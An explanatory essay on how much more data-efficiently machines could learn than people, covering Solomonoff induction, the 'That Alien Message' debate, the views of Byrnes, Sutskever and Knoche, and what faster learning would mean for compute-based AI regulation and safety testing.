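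### The best possible starting assumptions

Better assumptions leave a learner fewer bits to find. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner whose assumptions suit any world that follows computable rules. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives each L-bit program a starting weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more. After each observation, it discards the programs that predicted something else.

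Suppose the shortest program that produces the learner's observations is L bits long. This program is always right, so the learner never discards it, and the probability it gives to the whole history can't fall below 2^(−L). Taking logarithms gives

Σ log₂(1 ÷ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)) ≤ L

The left side is the learner's prediction error in bits, added up over all time. Pretraining reduces the same quantity in a language model. If the observations are yes-or-no answers, each wrong guess adds at least one bit, so in a world with a 1,000-bit program the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs.

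Solomonoff also proved a version for worlds that are partly random. The learner's error at each yes-or-no observation is the gap between its probability and the true one. The expected sum of the squared errors over all time is at most (ln 2 ÷ 2) × L, where L is now the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities.

No computer can run this method, because some programs run forever without producing another observation, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all. A computer could consider only short programs and stop each one after a while, but that would still take far too long. The rules of EMPA's simple games are only about 125 bits long, and a computer that tried a billion billion possibilities every second would need more than a trillion years to try all those of that length.

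Even a learner that knows the rules perfectly has to work out what to do. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that classical planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case. A learner can therefore be limited by computing power long after it has enough information.

### Where a thousandfold gain is possible

The room for improvement varies enormously from skill to skill. In this table, the figures for people are assumptions, except for the puzzle games.

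| Skill | What a person needs | The least any learner needs | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing a level of ARC-AGI-3 | 94 actions | about 41, perhaps fewer | 2.3 times, perhaps more |
| Learning 5,000 unrelated foreign words | 10 encounters with each | 1 encounter with each | 10 times |
| Finding one rule in a million from yes-or-no answers | 200 answers | 20 answers | 10 times |
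| Finding a breaking load to within 0.001 | 1,000 random tests | about 10 chosen tests | 100 times |
| Playing chess well, given the rules | 10,000 games | no games | no limit, with enough computing |

There is little room to learn vocabulary many times faster than people do. Nobody can work out from the rest of the Kalamang language that *leng* means "village", so a learner has to meet the word at least once, and people don't need a thousand encounters to remember it.

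In chess, by contrast, the rules already determine the best moves, so a learner could calculate everything a game would teach it. People need thousands of games because they can't do the calculation. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself on DeepMind's computers and needed none against anyone else. Mathematics is similar, as is programming when the program can be run and checked. In these fields a thousandfold reduction in outside experience is possible, and machines have already achieved some of it by using more computing.

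Driving, handling objects and running a business fall between these extremes. They depend on facts about the world that nobody can calculate, but a great many of these facts are available every second, and people may miss most of them. A thousandfold gain is conceivable for a skill that takes a person thousands of hours, but impossible for one a person learns in a few dozen tries, unless the machine starts with knowledge the person lacks.

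### A message from the stars

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the strongest claim about how much a learner could do with very little data. In the story, stars across the galaxy start to brighten or dim, one each second, and each change carries one bit. After about a month and a half, people on Earth have 4.2 million bits, which form a grid. The average IQ in this world is 140, and people as smart as Einstein are common. Scientists study the grid for ten years and arrive at two leading theories, one that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space and the other that it encodes a cellular automaton.

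Then the first 128 bits of a second grid arrive, and they fit the five-dimensional theory but none of the leading automaton theories. By the fifth grid, the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will receive.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence reasoning by Bayes' theorem, connected to a webcam, would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

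He accepts that information sets a limit, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But a limit can be very high, and he notes that a supernova's power is limited too. The raw numbers support this. If a program for general relativity took 10,000 bits, which is only a guess, a single grid from the story would contain 400 times as many.

However, the number of raw bits is a poor measure of how much useful information they contain. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the later frames of the video mostly repeat the earlier ones. Once the learner knows that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

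The apple's fall also has too many possible explanations. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything equally. In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but the force between two apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To explain the fall by gravity, the learner would have to imagine an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple.

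Bayes' theorem shows why more frames wouldn't help. For two theories A and B,

P(A | frames) ÷ P(B | frames) = [P(frames | A) ÷ P(frames | B)] × [P(A) ÷ P(B)]

If both theories predict the same frames, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the learner's preference between them doesn't change. To tell Einstein's theory from Newton's, physicists needed observations that the two theories predicted differently. These included a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the sun, which they photographed during an eclipse.

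A reader defending Yudkowsky replied that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when written as equations, even though it takes much more code to simulate, so a learner that favours simple laws should keep both in mind. Another argued that apples couldn't exist in a purely Newtonian world, because they depend on chemistry that Newton's laws don't explain. titotal answered that the apple and the grass in his illustrations were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory.

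As Yudkowsky worded it, the claim is hard to refute but has little bearing on learning speed. Solomonoff's learner considers every program, so it considers general relativity before it sees any frames. The weight a theory gets is what matters, and three frames of an apple can't give general relativity much. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) suggests that even titotal overstates how many possible universes three images could rule out. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power, since it would still have to obey the laws of physics.

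The story supports the critics on one point. Its people worked brilliantly on the first grid for years but couldn't decide between the two theories until they got 128 new bits. They also had an immense amount of time, since three days for the aliens are half a billion years for them, a ratio of about 60 billion to one. The story is therefore a better argument for thinking longer about existing data than for doing without new data. A machine might make discoveries from existing medical records or telescope images much faster than people do, if the answers are already in them.

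### Byrnes: an undiscovered algorithm

The limits show how much faster than people a machine could learn, but not how to build one. Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies brain algorithms as a research fellow at Astera, expects someone to discover a new kind of learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated in about 100 million similar units and starting from random connections. Nobody knows how this algorithm works. People with the same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets, although evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these.

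Byrnes thinks large language models lack this algorithm and will never reach superintelligence, because nearly all of their power comes from imitating human text. He contrasts them with deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, which he thinks a language model trained on text without grammar wouldn't do. He expects the new kind of AI to be more like AlphaZero, which took a long time to reach the level of a skilled person but very little extra work to go far beyond it.

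He predicts that such a system could learn everything from scratch on about one consumer gaming GPU. Training it to the level of an adult might take a couple of weeks. A processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁰ in two weeks. Even in 20 years, it would perform only about a fifth of the 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3.

Byrnes says this estimate rests mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only partly on how little data people need. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treats the brain's computing as an upper bound. If 100 trillion synapses each pass on one signal a second, and each signal equals one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and a gaming processor can match it. If each signal equals 1,000 operations, matching the brain would take 1,000 processors.

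Memory is a bigger problem for his estimate. A gaming processor with 32 GB can hold about 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or one for every 1,600 synapses. Byrnes would answer that much of what happens in a brain does nothing useful for thinking, just as a transistor has complicated physics but only needs to switch on and off. That may be true, but nobody has shown that it applies to more than 99.9% of the synapses.

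Byrnes argues that a simple core of intelligence could exist even though no one has found it yet, because it could be hard to find despite its value. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that mathematicians have failed for many years to solve the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. He also notes that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find.

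Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine. *TasteVal* found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts, which fits poorly with that view. He could fairly reply that none of the models invented anything truly new. His own test of general intelligence is much harder. It requires an AI, without human help, to write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue.

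Byrnes isn't alone in expecting a more efficient method. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* describes research on small networks that adjust their weights after every input, and suggests that it could lead to human-level AI much sooner than language models will. It also notes that a brain uses about as much power as a light bulb. This shows that learning with that little power is physically possible, but not that today's chips could do it.

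### Sutskever: better generalization

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), also thinks something fundamental is missing. In a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn in one situation helps them too little in others.

He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models resemble the first student, because companies train them on every programming problem they can find and then create more. He thinks this may explain why models do so well on tests but still make strange mistakes at work.

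Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people a large head start in seeing and moving. But he doesn't think evolution can explain how well people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning than AI systems do. This inference is weakened by the fact that mathematics can draw on older abilities, such as the inborn sense of space and small quantities that Chollet describes.

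Faster learning may partly depend on a better value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A teenager learning to drive can tell immediately that they are driving badly, while a model in ordinary reinforcement learning may take thousands of steps before it receives a score. Sutskever thinks value functions will reduce the computing needed, but that anything they can do can also be done without them, more slowly. He regards poor generalization as the deeper problem. He said he had ideas about solving it but couldn't discuss them publicly, so nobody outside his company can evaluate them.

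He compared the system he has in mind to a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager but still fairly ignorant, who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned. The combined model could be superintelligent even if it never improved its own learning algorithm.

Evidence from 2026 partly contradicts Sutskever's claim that models generalize dramatically worse than people. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's private games in about half as many actions as people, which would be surprising if the claim were true in every respect. But those games last only minutes, and nothing Astra learned was stored in its weights. The claim still fits cases where training has to produce a lasting skill. In Han and McClelland's experiment, for example, fine-tuned models memorised the facts but couldn't reverse them.

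### Knoche: known parts and more computing

In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a LessWrong reply to Byrnes, Samuel Knoche argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and that researchers already know roughly how to close the rest. They would need to combine learned world models with good reward functions, replay of old experience, synthetic data and a way to keep learning after training. Companies have had little reason to do this because text was plentiful and computers can easily check code and mathematics.

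Knoche also rejects the opposite conclusion, that human-level AI must be far away because nobody knows how to make machines learn as efficiently as people. He attributes this view to Yarrow Bouchard. Knoche expects progress without a wholly new paradigm, but thinks the improvements will mostly require more computing for each real example. He estimates that training a human-level system would take at least 1,000 times the computing that the best consumer processor can provide.

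Much of the evidence fits his view. EfficientZero V2 needs less real play because it simulates hundreds of millions of moves, and the Stanford ensembles needed less text because they used about 11,000 times more computing. But the amount of computing is also a problem for his view. Even on the generous assumption that 11,000 times more computing reduces the text needed tenfold, three such reductions, enough for a thousandfold saving, would multiply the computing by more than a trillion. The known parts can therefore produce very large gains only if they work much better together than ensembles do, or if the learner can reuse what it learned elsewhere.

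One LessWrong reader objected that researchers could have all the ingredients and still not know how to combine them, since the ingredients of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had existed for years before anyone put them together. Another thought Knoche had left out an essential ability, planning in large steps. People first plan a step such as "go to the station" and fill in the details later, while most learned world models predict one small action at a time.

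Branwen suggests training an extremely large network on a small, varied set of data, with much bigger changes to its weights at each step than developers normally allow. The network would perform badly for most of its training and memorize little, but it might end up generalizing as people do. Training one would also help answer the open question of what a network as large as the brain could learn from as many words as a child hears. Branwen himself rates the idea as unlikely.

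In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks how different a new paradigm would have to be. He treats AI methods as a family tree, with neural networks near the root, deep learning on a later branch and transformers on a later one still. On this tree, Knoche expects human-level AI to be a close relative of today's models, while Byrnes expects a distant one. Sutskever hasn't revealed enough to place him.

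| | What he predicts that the others don't | What would count against him |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | An obscure method goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years, on cheap hardware | A language model builds a billion-dollar business without help |
| Sutskever | A new principle of generalization produces a system that starts out ignorant and can learn any job | Today's training methods make practice in one field pay off widely in others |
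| Knoche | Learning improves unevenly as researchers add known parts, usually at the cost of more computing | A system trained from nothing on a gaming computer reaches adult ability |

### What follows for controlling AI through computing

Many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling computing power. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which governments can find and inspect far more easily than ideas. A government could, for example, require safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

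If Byrnes is right, that rule would miss the most dangerous systems. A gaming processor running for 20 years would stay below 1% of the threshold. He expects that once the method became known, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train a superintelligence, so watching large data centres would help only a little. He also doubts that governments could stop researchers from publishing experiments with small models. He thinks a group far ahead of the others could slow things down by months at best by keeping its method secret, so safety researchers need to do their work before the method looks important.

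Knoche reaches the opposite conclusion, that control over training remains useful if better learning takes more computing. He is less confident about controlling the use of a trained model, which can be much smaller than the system that produced it. Someone might run a human-level model on a gaming computer, but he thinks they would struggle to make it learn much more on the same machine.

Sutskever recalls that researchers built AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom, on two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. A regulator watching for large training runs would have missed both discoveries. But he expects the best version of any new method to benefit from much more computing power, so the regulator would probably notice when companies began to scale it up.

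A fixed threshold also weakens over time, even without a breakthrough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. If that continues, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months, and two weeks on a gaming processor would be enough in under eight years. The trend may well slow before then, and large companies would meanwhile have moved on to stronger models. Controlling access to computing is therefore better at limiting who has the most capable AI than at keeping a particular ability from spreading.

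Faster learning would also complicate safety testing. Regulators and companies mostly assess a model before release, assuming it won't change much afterwards. Byrnes points out that an AI that keeps learning may fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. The same would be true of the AI Sutskever compares to a 15-year-old, which would do its most important learning on the job. A rule based on the size of the original training run wouldn't count that learning, so regulators would have to keep testing such a system while it was in use.
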